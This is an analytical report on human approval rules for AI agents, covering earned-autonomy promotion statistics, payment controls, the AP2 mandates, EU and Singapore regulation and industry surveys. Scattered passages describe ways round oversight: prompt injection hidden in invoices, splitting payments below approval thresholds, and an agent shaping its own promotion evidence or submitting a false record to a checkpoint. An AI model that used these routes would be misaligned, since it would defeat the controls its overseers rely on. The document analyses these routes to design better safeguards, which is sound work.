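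In a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, Weber and Taneja tested how their system handles a change of topic. One language model wrote advice and another scored it from 0 to 1 on six qualities. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and the score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770. Switching to a different way of generating answers brought the average back to 0.957. The pilot included no promotions to greater freedom, and they report no confidence intervals. The scoring model also ranked the candidate answers, so some of the recovery may reflect that model's biases.

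Shajari tested the software with a simulated broker, keeping the model, prompt and tools fixed while changing the market to a type that the evidence didn't cover. The software cut the largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew live trading, then restored both when the market returned to normal. It also refused an order authorised before a cut. An irrelevant change to the dashboard's colour theme had no effect. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent could still trade live on the same evidence, with a $5,000 limit. The tests show that the program follows its rules, but not that those rules prevent losses. Shajari did not test gradually expanding an agent's freedom from a low starting point.

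The best evidence that measured performance can justify less review comes from a narrower task, answering questions about financial reports. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) used one AI system to answer the questions and another to score the answers. Experts marked a sample, and a statistical test then set the score an answer needed for release without review. As the experts marked more answers, the share released rose from 2.50% to 24.17% on questions held back for testing, while about 1.20% of released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on a run of high scores either exceeded the 5% error limit or released at most 1.30% of answers.

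That is a real gain, but people still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions. The AI systems also did not change over time, and they gave answers rather than taking actions.

### How many clean actions are enough

Cho and Sun's test asks how likely the experts would be to find so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. The calculation is simplest when they find none. If an agent gets a fraction q of its actions wrong, and the actions are independent, the chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

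(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean actions, the bound is therefore about 1%. The true rate could be far lower, but if it were above 1%, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean actions. The wait depends on how often the agent does the task:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean actions needed | Refunds, at 100 a day | Transfers, at 10 a day | Bank-detail changes, at 5 a week |
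|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | Under a day | 6 days | 12 weeks |
| 1% | 300 | 3 days | 30 days | 60 weeks |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 days | 300 days | 11.5 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300 days | 8 years | 115 years |

By this standard, the promotion rules above require rather little evidence. After 50 error-free actions, the length of AWS's window, an agent's true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. The refund agent that qualified under the Digital Apprentice's formula, with three corrections in its last 100 refunds, could have a true rate as high as 7.6%. The Cloud Security Alliance sets minimum times rather than minimum numbers of actions, so an agent that acts ten times a week could finish its eight weeks as a Senior with only 80 error-free actions. That record supports an error rate below about 3.7%, which is well short of showing 99% accuracy.

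Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. An agent that gets 5% of its actions wrong has only about an 8% chance of getting through a given set of 50 without a mistake. But if the company watches up to twenty such sets and promotes the agent after the first clean one, the chance of promotion is about 80%. Cho and Sun test many possible release rules on the same answers, so they correct for a similar problem. A company could set a stricter standard after each failed attempt.

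The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials, which agents' actions often are not. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 520 runs of agents working at a command line. The runs covered only 13 tasks, and attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together, so the 520 runs carried about as much information as 30 independent ones. If all 520 had succeeded, the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, but 30 independent runs would support a bound of about 10%.

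Gan and colleagues tested a standard method that assumes runs are independent on another set of 512 browser runs over 32 tasks. Its errors exceeded the permitted rate in 17.5% of resamples, when the method is supposed to limit this to 5%. They couldn't make it fail in simulations designed to break it, so it may fail only on some kinds of data. Cases in the marketplace can still depend on each other. A thousand refunds for one seller's cracked kettles, for example, provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than a thousand.

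### Why small actions can't justify large ones

In the approval rule, p × d × (1 − r) × L > c, putting 3/n in place of p, the chance of error, gives the number of clean actions a company needs before it can drop approval:

n > 3 × d × (1 − r) × L / c

With the earlier figures, 21 clean refunds of $40 are enough. Transfers of $20,000 require 7,560, which would take just over two years at ten a day. Changes of bank details, with $6,000 at risk and a $5 phone call as the review, require 2,268, or nearly nine years at five a week. The number required grows in proportion to the loss, and large actions are usually rarer than small ones.

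The 95% bound is a cautious standard. A company could instead use an average estimate of the error rate, such as 1/(n + 2), which assumes all rates are equally likely beforehand. That cuts the requirement to about a third, but the transfers would still take more than eight months.

The bound holds only for actions like those in the record, so a team should not count the refunds towards the transfers. Suppose one action in a thousand is large, and the agent gets every small action right and half the large ones wrong. A random run of 300 actions would still have an 86% chance of containing no errors. Large payments may also need different checks, and thieves have more reason to attack them.

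It is better to build a separate record on large actions while people still approve them. Constructed test cases can add to that record faster. AWS mixes a few artificial requests whose correct responses are known into ordinary traffic, and the Cloud Security Alliance requires adversarial testing before an agent becomes a Principal. These cases only cover mistakes that somebody thought to include, and variations on the same few cases aren't independent trials.

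For most companies, earned autonomy suits frequent, low-stakes actions much better than rare, high-stakes ones. Similarly, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents with good reputation scores standing permission for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easily reversed, but calls for permissions that adapt to the risk in high-stakes fields such as healthcare.

### When an old record stops applying

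An agent's old record is less trustworthy after a model update, because the new version may make mistakes that the old one didn't. AWS tests each change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools before release, and blocks the new version if it makes a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test case. AWS doesn't say whether a version that passes keeps the agent's tier. If it does, the trust score will include the old version's actions until the new one has completed 50 of its own.

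Shajari proposes keeping only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or requiring approval until new tests are complete. Either is safer than carrying over every permission, but it makes long records hard to build. If the marketplace replaces its model every six months, it will never collect two years of clean transfers from one version. It could run the new model on old requests to see whether its decisions differ from the old model's, but that wouldn't show how the new model would handle new kinds of fraud.

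Success on one task may not carry over to another either. The Digital Apprentice therefore promotes each skill separately. Under AWS's tiers, a good general score could let the marketplace's agent change bank details without approval, unless the company added a rule against it. Companies that promote by skill still have to decide how broad each skill is. "Refunds" could cover both cracked kettles and disputed $900 cameras. Splitting them makes each record more relevant, but the camera disputes will take much longer to reach 300 clean cases.

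Conditions can change while the model and the task stay the same. Shajari's software can respond before any mistake occurs, but only to changes that somebody listed in advance. The other schemes rely heavily on demoting an agent after a mistake, which protects later actions but doesn't prevent that first mistake. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a similar ladder for personal agents, argues that limited early authority limits the damage from early mistakes. That works for a $40 refund, but the first mistake with a $20,000 transfer may be the loss that approval was supposed to prevent.

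The most basic objection comes from Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, who argue that good performance should never raise the upper limit on what an agent may do. The agent often produces the evidence itself, for instance by running the tests that it then passes, so it has some control over its own promotion. They would let the record widen permission only below a fixed ceiling:

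Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

Here Pₜ is the set of effects the agent may have at time t, Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the set the system proposes on the evidence so far, B is the ceiling, and ∩ keeps only what is in both sets. The marketplace might set a ceiling that allows refunds of up to $200 each and no changes to bank details. A good record of refunds could then raise the agent's limit from $0 to $200, but it could never allow the agent to change a seller's bank details.

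Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects stay within the ceiling if the software checks every action, correctly predicts its effects, and is beyond the agent's control. They have not measured how the scheme performs in practice. They object to automatic increases, but a person can still raise the ceiling by issuing a new grant. They concede that the ceiling is hard to choose, since a high one gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work.

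## Approval rules for payments, credit and other financial decisions

Moving money is the standard example of an action an agent shouldn't take alone. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* describes a typical arrangement in which an accounts-payable agent may reconcile invoices and flag discrepancies but can't release funds without escalation.

The loss from a wrong payment is immediate and sometimes permanent. A customer can usually dispute a card purchase, but once an instant bank transfer has arrived, the sender may need the recipient's cooperation to get the money back, and a thief won't cooperate. Approval rules are also much easier to write for payments than for emails, because every payment has an amount.

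*Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a draft submitted to the body that sets many internet standards, describes a shift in how thieves target payments. They used to steal a card or a payment instruction that the business had already prepared. Now they may take over a session that already has permission to pay, or hide instructions in an invoice that an accounts-payable agent will read. Every login check passes because the agent has authority to pay, but the money goes to the wrong place. Human staff fall for the same trick when an email that seems to come from a supplier gives them new bank details.

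Finally, a specific person has to answer for the money. Lawyers writing about the UK on Mondaq, a legal-news site, expect consumers and regulators to hold firms and their senior managers responsible for the AI systems they use. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) lists responsibility for errors, consumer protection and financial stability among the concerns that autonomous financial agents heighten. Managers who will be blamed for a bad transfer have a reason to review transfers before they go through.

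### Controls on an agent that pays

Approval is only one of the controls a company can put on a paying agent, and each has its own gap:

| Control | What it can prevent | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | One very large mistake | Many smaller payments |
| Limit per day or month | A long run of payments | Losses up to the limit, in every period until someone notices |
| Approved payees | Payments to strangers | A new account number under an approved name |
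| Approval above a threshold | Large payments that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Anything below the threshold, and anything the reviewer misses |
| Signed proof of what the customer authorised | Payments outside the signed terms | Bad purchases within them |

A limit per payment is the simplest of these rules and the easiest to get around. FSI-AgentGov's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Trigger Definitions* (2026), a self-published set of sample rules for financial firms, sets a $5,000 approval threshold for customer-facing agents. An agent could move $490,000 in one hundred payments of $4,900 without reaching that threshold. Other sample rules would stop some of these payments, because any wire transfer needs the treasury team's approval and a company can add a rule that covers every transaction between 6 pm and 8 am. But a hundred card payments at noon would still go through, because none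 of the rules applies to their combined total.

The remedy, as with the marketplace's refunds, is a limit on the running total. With a limit of $10,000 a day, the software would let two payments of $4,900 through and hold the third, which would bring the total to $14,700. The most the company can then lose without anyone's approval is the daily limit times the number of days before somebody notices. That is $70,000 if its accountants check the payments weekly and about $300,000 if they check monthly, so the company probably wants a monthly limit as well.

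The software also has to include payments still in progress in the total. Otherwise, if an agent submits a hundred requests at once, each one may be checked against a total of zero and approved. A company that runs several agents needs a combined total for all of them. If the total resets at midnight, an agent can spend two days' allowance within a few minutes, which a rolling 24-hour total would prevent. The drawback of these limits is that legitimate payments will also reach them on a busy day, and a supervisor will then have to review further payments.

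Approving payees is often a better use of a supervisor's time than approving payments. A company that pays a supplier every week makes 52 payments a year, and one phone call to confirm the account protects all of them. This works only if the software compares account numbers rather than names and the agent cannot edit the list of approved payees. Otherwise, a thief could email the agent and get it to change an existing supplier's account details.

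FSI-AgentGov's rules also set a target for reviewers to approve more than 90% of what they see. This works against the rules, because a supervisor can meet the target by approving everything.

### Buying while the customer is away

The company that runs the agent sets all of these limits. But when an agent shops for a consumer, the shop and the card issuer also need to know what the consumer agreed to. Existing payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation for AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025. AP2 replaces the click with mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital documents, so anyone who checks them can detect a later change.

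Version 0.2 added support for what Google calls "Human Not Present" payments. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the release to 28 April 2026. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. Google's example of an absent customer is somebody who wants tickets the moment they go on sale. With invented prices, the purchase would run roughly like this:

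1. The customer signs two open mandates before she leaves. The Checkout Mandate, as the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog describes it, covers what she wants and on what conditions, say two tickets for one concert at no more than $150 each. The Payment Mandate covers how she will pay, say with one particular card and a budget of $300.
2. When the sale opens, the agent finds two tickets at $140 each, and the shop finalises a checkout for $280.
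3. The mandates then close. In the closed state, explains Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, they record authorisation for a specific amount tied to that finalised checkout.
4. Because the customer isn't there to sign, the agent signs with its own cryptographic key. The open mandate that she signed earlier is what gives the key its authority, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*.

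A customer who is present can authorise the final checkout herself. AP2's earlier documentation called for a Cart Mandate when the customer approves an exact basket and an Intent Mandate when she sets conditions and leaves. Only the Cart Mandate is prior approval. Under an Intent Mandate, the agent makes the $280 purchase without approval, but within limits that the customer set and signed.

A signed mandate is still much better than an unsigned instruction in a chat window. If a thief's hidden text gets the agent to buy a $300 gift card, the purchase won't match the customer's mandate for concert tickets, and a shop or card issuer that compares the two can refuse it. The mandate also provides a signed record if the customer later denies having agreed to anything.

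A mandate doesn't protect the customer on terms she forgot to include. If she didn't say where she wanted to sit, the agent could buy two seats behind a pillar and still be following her instructions. An open mandate that allowed purchases of up to $50 each, with no overall budget, would have the same weakness as the $5,000 threshold. Eco points out that AP2 also doesn't establish who the agent is. Visa has a separate protocol for that, and the two can work together.

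### Binding law on credit decisions

A wrong credit decision does a different kind of harm. When a lender's agent wrongly refuses a loan, no money leaves the account, and the person who loses is the applicant. A spending limit is no help here. The binding European rules that most directly require human involvement in financial decisions concern credit, while most of the recent guidance on agents concerns controls that a firm can apply to payments and credit alike:

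| Text | Status | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding EU law | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding EU law | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management | Supervisory expectations | In two phases, from October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic finance | Voluntary industry reference | No date |

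Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Where the lender relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can demand that a person intervene and can contest the result.

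Article 22 therefore doesn't require prior approval of every loan. A lender that qualifies for an exception can let its agent decide and offer human intervention afterwards, but any other lender needs a person to make the decision. European data-protection authorities have advised that this person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so a clerk who rubber-stamps the agent's refusals wouldn't be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

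The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, interpreting and overriding their output, and stopping them. Lenders that use them must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed it.

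Even then, Article 14 won't require anyone to confirm each credit score. The Act requires human confirmation, by at least two people, only for certain biometric identification systems. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary payments, so the marketplace could let its agent issue refunds without breaching Article 14. Other laws on payments and fraud would still apply.

### Guidance from financial regulators

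The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has published two documents on the subject in 2026, and one carries more weight than the other. The weightier document is a set of guidelines on AI risk management, issued on 7 October, which covers all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), the guidelines set out supervisory expectations, and MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. Breaching MAS guidelines isn't an offence in itself, but MAS may consider a breach when it assesses a firm's risk.

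The guidelines ask firms to match their controls to the risk, which depends partly on how much autonomy the AI system has. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that AI for credit decisions and insurance underwriting needs more scrutiny and stronger controls, while a firm that uses AI to proofread emails may need only a basic policy. A firm also remains accountable for AI that another company built. Human oversight is part of the second phase, so firms have two years to put it in place. Neither newspaper reports an amount above which a person must approve a payment.

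The other document, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), is more specific about agents but has less force. MAS and a group of financial firms published this framework in July. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. SAFR places a software checkpoint between an agent's decision and the action itself. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the checkpoint first verifies the agent's identity against a register. It then checks the proposed action against the firm's own rulebook, which can include the customer's mandate, and records the result in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

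The software can deny an action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which means the action goes ahead but is flagged for monitoring (Fintech News Singapore). Only escalation involves prior approval. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that determine the choice: reversibility, the amount of money, the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. On the marketplace, a routine refund might go through automatically, an unusually large one might go to a supervisor, and a payment to a closed account would fail. Under SAFR, the firm decides where to set the boundaries between these outcomes.

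Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) interprets SAFR as a move from human sign-off to a software check. That seems right for routine payments, although the rest are still escalated to a human approver. Charltons also expects MAS inspectors to ask about SAFR eventually, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore became expectations. But Baker McKenzie notes that the paper disclaims any indication of future guidance.

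A checkpoint can evaluate only the information it receives. In one version of SAFR, the agent itself produces the record of what it proposes to do and why. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges that an attacker's hidden instructions could lead the agent to submit a false but consistent record. An independent record of the agent's requests would make the deception easier to catch. Boksic's employer sells software that keeps such records, but the point is sound.

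The UK debate has focused more on responsibility than on approval. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee warned that a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance could expose consumers to serious harm, and called for clearer guidance on what senior managers are responsible for. TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, an opinion piece by an executive at the automation firm UiPath, cites the warning and proposes that low-risk administrative work may need only monitoring, while restricting a bank account or rejecting an insurance claim should need much more human oversight. The proposal is sensible, but it is a vendor's suggestion, not a binding rule.

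American firms should be similarly careful with rules that a third party presents under a regulator's name. FSI-AgentGov presents four levels of autonomy under the name of FINRA, the body that supervises US brokerage firms, and recommends approval before material actions at the second level. But it warns that the levels are its own interpretation and tells readers to check FINRA's publication. Its requirement that a credit officer review every lending recommendation is a sample rule that firms can adopt or ignore.

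### Five levels for investment advice

*CoPilot-Finance* proposes a graduated trust model for investment advice, where customers may lose money slowly and for reasons unrelated to the adviser. The AI system's role has five levels, from passively displaying information to full autonomy under certain conditions. An algorithm selects the level based on the complexity of the decision, the human adviser's expertise and current market risk. The system also adjusts the detail of its explanations to the adviser's proficiency.

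It also helps to take the adviser's expertise into account, because a novice may be unable to judge a complicated recommendation that an expert could check in a minute. In that case, requiring the novice's approval would mostly add delay.

Nobody has yet tested the scheme on people. A simulation with 48 synthetic adviser profiles estimated a 28% improvement in decision quality and a 35% reduction in decision time. Those figures depend on how the simulated advisers behave, and real advisers might trust the system too much or ignore it. A trial with human participants is planned, subject to ethical approval.

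### What review costs a bank

Firms have a financial reason to keep approval thresholds high. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up 20 to 25%. McKinsey cites its own analysis for these figures but gives no sample of banks or method. The figures exclude fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

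In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB writes that McKinsey "found" these shares, and argues from them that too much human approval can cancel the savings from automation. Pan adds that the figures will differ across workflows. The shares are best treated as McKinsey's rough estimate for one kind of agent.

If the estimate is right, a bank would save far more by reviewing less than by using a cheaper model. At the midpoint of each range, halving the number of reviews would cut variable costs by about 36%, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by about 11%. Halving the time spent on each review would also save 36%, but it would encourage rubber-stamping, so raising the threshold for review is the safer way to save.

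McKinsey's other figures give a very rough estimate of what one review costs. Its example agent, which helps new customers open accounts, costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year for 2,500 customers and about $5,000 more for another 2,500, or $2 per additional customer. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of cases in this kind of work. If oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the $2, as it does for the customer-service agent, each review costs between $7 and $15. In the earlier calculation, a $5 review of a bank transfer broke even at about $1,590. At $7 to $15 per review, the break-even point would be roughly $2,200 to $4,800.

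Oversight can make up a large share of the total cost without being too expensive. If token prices halved and nothing else changed, oversight's share would rise to about 82%. McKinsey also gives an illustration in which opening a bank account takes five to seven agents and two to four teams of people to oversee them. The total cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, and the reviewers account for a large part of that lower cost.

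Pan would keep human judgement for cases such as suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty, and let agents assemble documents alone. A bank may also need to keep some reviews for accountability, even if the reviewers rarely change anything. A European lender that relies on consent to automate loan decisions can't legally refuse an applicant's request for human intervention just because it costs more than it saves.

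## Surveys in which few teams let agents act without approval

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 found that between 6% and 15% of respondents give AI agents the most freedom, or are ready to. The other teams might still let agents do many things without approval, because most of the questions were about whether agents may act alone in general, or across a whole company. A team with a graduated trust model can truthfully answer no while its agent takes hundreds of actions a day without approval.

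### What developers allow

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports a late April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other working professionals. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran the survey itself, so the sample probably leans towards people who use the site. Of those who answered, 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey.

The question about autonomy concerned people's current workflows: "do you currently allow AI agents to complete tasks without your intervention?" Each answer came with a description, which matters more than its label:

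| Answer | Share | What the respondent does |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 36% | Reviews all output before the agent changes anything or opens a file |
| Rarely | 24% | Reviews most of the work, and often stops the agent to do so |
| Sometimes | 19% | Leaves simple tasks to the agent, but often halts complex ones |
| Often | 15% | Leaves both kinds to the agent, watches closely and occasionally stops it |
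| Mostly | 6% | Lets the agent work on both kinds for long periods without intervening |

Only respondents who answered "never" require prior approval for every action, even opening a file. The 15% who answered "often" rely on monitoring instead. Across the last three answers, 40% of respondents let an agent finish at least simple tasks alone.

In the post's text, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, but "never" and "rarely" add up to 60% in this chart. Rounding could account for at most one point of the gap, and sampling error can't explain it if both figures describe the same people. The text and the charts may come from slightly different versions of the data. The share who see cost as a barrier also differs, at 38% in the text and 35% in the chart that Stack Overflow published with it. Stack Overflow doesn't explain either difference, but three points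 hardly matter here.

Stack Overflow also makes a more misleading claim in the text, that 60% of respondents block agents from making unapproved changes to a system. That number matches the combined share who answered "never" or "rarely". If it comes from there, the description is too strong, because people who answered "rarely" review most of their agents' work but let some of it go ahead without review. 36% reported reviewing everything beforehand, and the other 64% let an agent do at least something without that review.

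Even the 36% are describing their habits from memory. A developer who means to read every change may still accept a long one without reading it, and would probably still answer "never".

Stack Overflow doesn't state how many people answered this question. The question makes sense only for people who use agents, who were 59% of the 1,100 respondents, or about 650 people. If those 650 answered it, the 6% at the permissive end is about 39 people.

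This caution is a little surprising, because a developer can usually undo an edit to code before anyone releases it. But the other terms in the approval rule may favor requiring approval. When asked whether they were concerned about the accuracy of what agents produce, 47% of respondents definitely agreed and another 35% somewhat agreed, which suggests that many developers expect a high error rate, p. The extra work a review adds, c, may also be small, since someone will have to read the code anyway.

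### Permission across several business functions

Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT-services company, reported in November 2026 that 10% of enterprises let AI agents execute decisions "without human approval across multiple functions or business areas" (TCS, 2026). It surveyed 1,333 senior executives in 25 countries and 12 industries, all from organisations with annual revenues of at least $500 million.

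The announcement's headline shortens this to "just 10% let AI act without human oversight". Replacing "approval" with "oversight" wrongly implies that nobody monitors or reviews the agents at these companies. The headline also drops the condition about multiple functions. If the marketplace let its agent pay small refunds without approval but used no agents in finance or purchasing, it would not belong to the 10%, because all its unapproved actions would be in customer service.

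The remaining 90% can therefore include companies where a person approves every action, companies that allow unapproved actions in a single department, and companies with no agents at all. TCS's announcement gives no breakdown, and the third type may be common. Only 9% of the executives reported having agents that could securely coordinate work across the company's applications. A company whose agents can't yet work across departments has little reason to decide whether they may do so without approval.

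TCS attributes the low figure to concerns about security, governance and resilience, and its chief AI officer thinks companies are right to hold back. Those concerns are probably part of the explanation. But TCS sells help with AI projects, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap between what companies gain from AI and what they let it do.

Genpact, another company that runs business processes for clients, found something similar with HFS Research. Express Computer's *Genpact and HFS Research* reports that nearly 80% of 545 senior executives in 11 industries said their organisations ran agents in supervised modes, with people keeping final approval over most actions. "Most" is imprecise, as Stack Overflow's "rarely" was, and could mean 70% of actions or 99%.

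A larger Genpact survey, published in November 2026, asked 2,005 executives in 17 industries for their own assessments (Mills, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*). On average, AI led or fully handled 40% of decision processes, more than twice the share of a year earlier, according to StartupCafe's Romanian-language report, *79% dintre companii folosesc deja agenți AI în activitatea curentă, dar doar*. Yet people still made or checked the decision in at least 87% of cases.

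Both figures can be true if an agent prepares a decision and a person then looks at it. But they don't show whether the person looks before or after the agent acts. "Decide or check" covers both a supervisor who releases a payment and an auditor who reads about it the following month, and only the supervisor gives prior approval.

### Approval in security and IT operations

The cybersecurity company Darktrace asked security professionals about the level of AI autonomy in their security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems for attacks. Its answers come closer than the others to separating prior approval from the alternatives:

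- High (14%): the AI can act independently, including by taking some remediation actions.
- Medium (70%): the AI can act with human approval.
- Low (13%): the AI only recommends.
- None (2%): the AI plays no part in decisions.

The remaining 1% weren't sure. Darktrace gives no sample size or dates with these figures, so their precision is hard to judge.

Remediation means dealing with the problem, for example by cutting an infected laptop off from the network. Waiting for an analyst's approval is risky because an attack can spread in the meantime. The 70% that keep the approval step anyway probably do so either because most of their actions can wait or because they fear a wrong remediation more than a slow one, since shutting down the wrong server can stop a business for a day.

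Among teams whose AI takes any action, the share with high autonomy is 14 out of 84, or about 17%. Even this probably understates unapproved action, because each respondent had to pick one level for the whole centre. A team that lets its AI isolate laptops without approval, but requires approval before it touches a server, could answer "high" because the AI takes some actions independently, or "medium" because others need approval. Darktrace's survey had no separate answer for this graduated trust model. Ivanti, an IT software company, asked about particular actions instead, and half of its 1,500 respondents reported AI isolating risky devices autonomously, according to Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026).

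Darktrace also found that executives were more likely than others to report high autonomy, at 18%. It suggests that leaders overestimate how advanced their deployed technology is, while the people doing the work see it more realistically. That may be right, but the executives and the analysts may also come from different companies, and an analyst may not know every setting that somebody else chose. Without records from the systems themselves, we can't tell from the survey who is right.

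A much larger share of respondents favoured approval in an October 2026 survey on IT operations by Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring networks and applications. Riverbed surveyed 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight*. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* reports that 77% said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval. In Australia the figure was 84%.

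A company that hesitates to let an agent restart services at night may still do it, because the alternative is paying someone to stay awake. Press coverage has tended to overstate the finding. ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* reports that 77% "didn't want to allow" such decisions. The full headline of The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) includes "77% Require Human Approval", and only this wording describes a rule that would stop an agent.

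The other 23% doesn't measure how many teams let AI act without approval either. Respondents whose companies don't use AI in IT operations might report no hesitation, and many companies have little automation of any kind. Help Net Security reports that 19% of respondents' IT operations are automated.

In Riverbed's survey, 51% of respondents also said they lacked enough oversight of their agents' performance and reliability. A company in that position can't calculate an error rate, so it can't apply any of the promotion rules for earned autonomy. If it stopped requiring approval, it would be guessing that its agents were reliable, largely regardless of the decision involved. Riverbed sells tools that would help with this, so it has an interest in the finding, but the reasoning holds regardless of the source.

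Dynatrace, which also sells monitoring software, reports a share of decisions instead of a share of respondents: humans verify 69% of the decisions that AI agents make. If that is accurate, nobody verifies the other 31%, and some of the 69% may also have gone ahead without approval, because a human can verify a decision after the agent has acted. Dynatrace also found that 45% of respondents had difficulty defining when agents may act autonomously and when they need approval. People who haven't settled that question may struggle to answer it accurately in a survey.

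### Surveys of trust and plans

Two surveys from 2025 produced low figures that are easy to mistake for the share of teams that let agents act without approval. In May and June of that year, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people in charge of IT applications at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific. It reported that 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which it defined as "goal driven AI tools that do not require human oversight".

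Gartner's 15% figure overstates the use of such agents, because it includes people who were only considering them. It may also greatly understate how common it is to let agents act without approval, because the definition excludes any agent that needs someone to monitor it or review its work. Gartner's release doesn't give enough information to correct for either error.

The figure does show a lack of interest in dropping oversight altogether. In the same survey, 75% were piloting or deploying agents of some kind, or had already deployed them. Even if everyone in the 15% belonged to this group, four in five of its members weren't considering a fully autonomous agent. Only 19% had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

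Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, a commercial research unit of the magazine's publisher, surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide in July 2025. Workato, which sells an automation platform, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the research. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *HBR*, an article for Fortune, that 6% of respondents fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes autonomously. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or non-core processes.

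Trusting an agent is different from letting it act without approval. A manager may trust an agent completely but still have to approve its payments because the auditors insist, or distrust it but leave it running because nobody has time to check. The 6% figure also concerns core processes, where a mistake is likely to be expensive. The 43% figure is more informative about unapproved action, since some of the leaders who trust agents with routine tasks presumably let them do those tasks alone, though the survey can't show how many.

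Most of these leaders also had little experience with agentic AI. Only 9% said their organisation had fully deployed it, while half were still piloting it or exploring uses. Their answers may have changed since, as Stack Overflow's figure for agent use at work rose quickly over the following year.

More recent surveys by other organisations also asked about trust and plans, and some of the answers are less cautious. In the Genpact and HFS survey, 22% of organisations were comfortable granting agents broad autonomy. In Cisco's (2026) research on network operations, 24% of 1,396 respondents endorsed full autonomy with no human oversight. But Cisco also reports that all its respondents set conditions for trusting the AI, and the conditions include approval gates and ways to override it. An approval gate is a form of human oversight, so at least some of the 24% can't have meant the phrase literally.

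Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61% of the leaders it surveyed expect most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with humans providing oversight. Gartner's definition of a fully autonomous agent rules out the need for oversight, so agents that act without approval while staff watch them would fit only Deloitte's description. The gap between Gartner's 15% and Deloitte's 61% therefore partly reflects different definitions, as well as a year of growing confidence and the difference between plans and forecasts.

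### How a cautious company would answer

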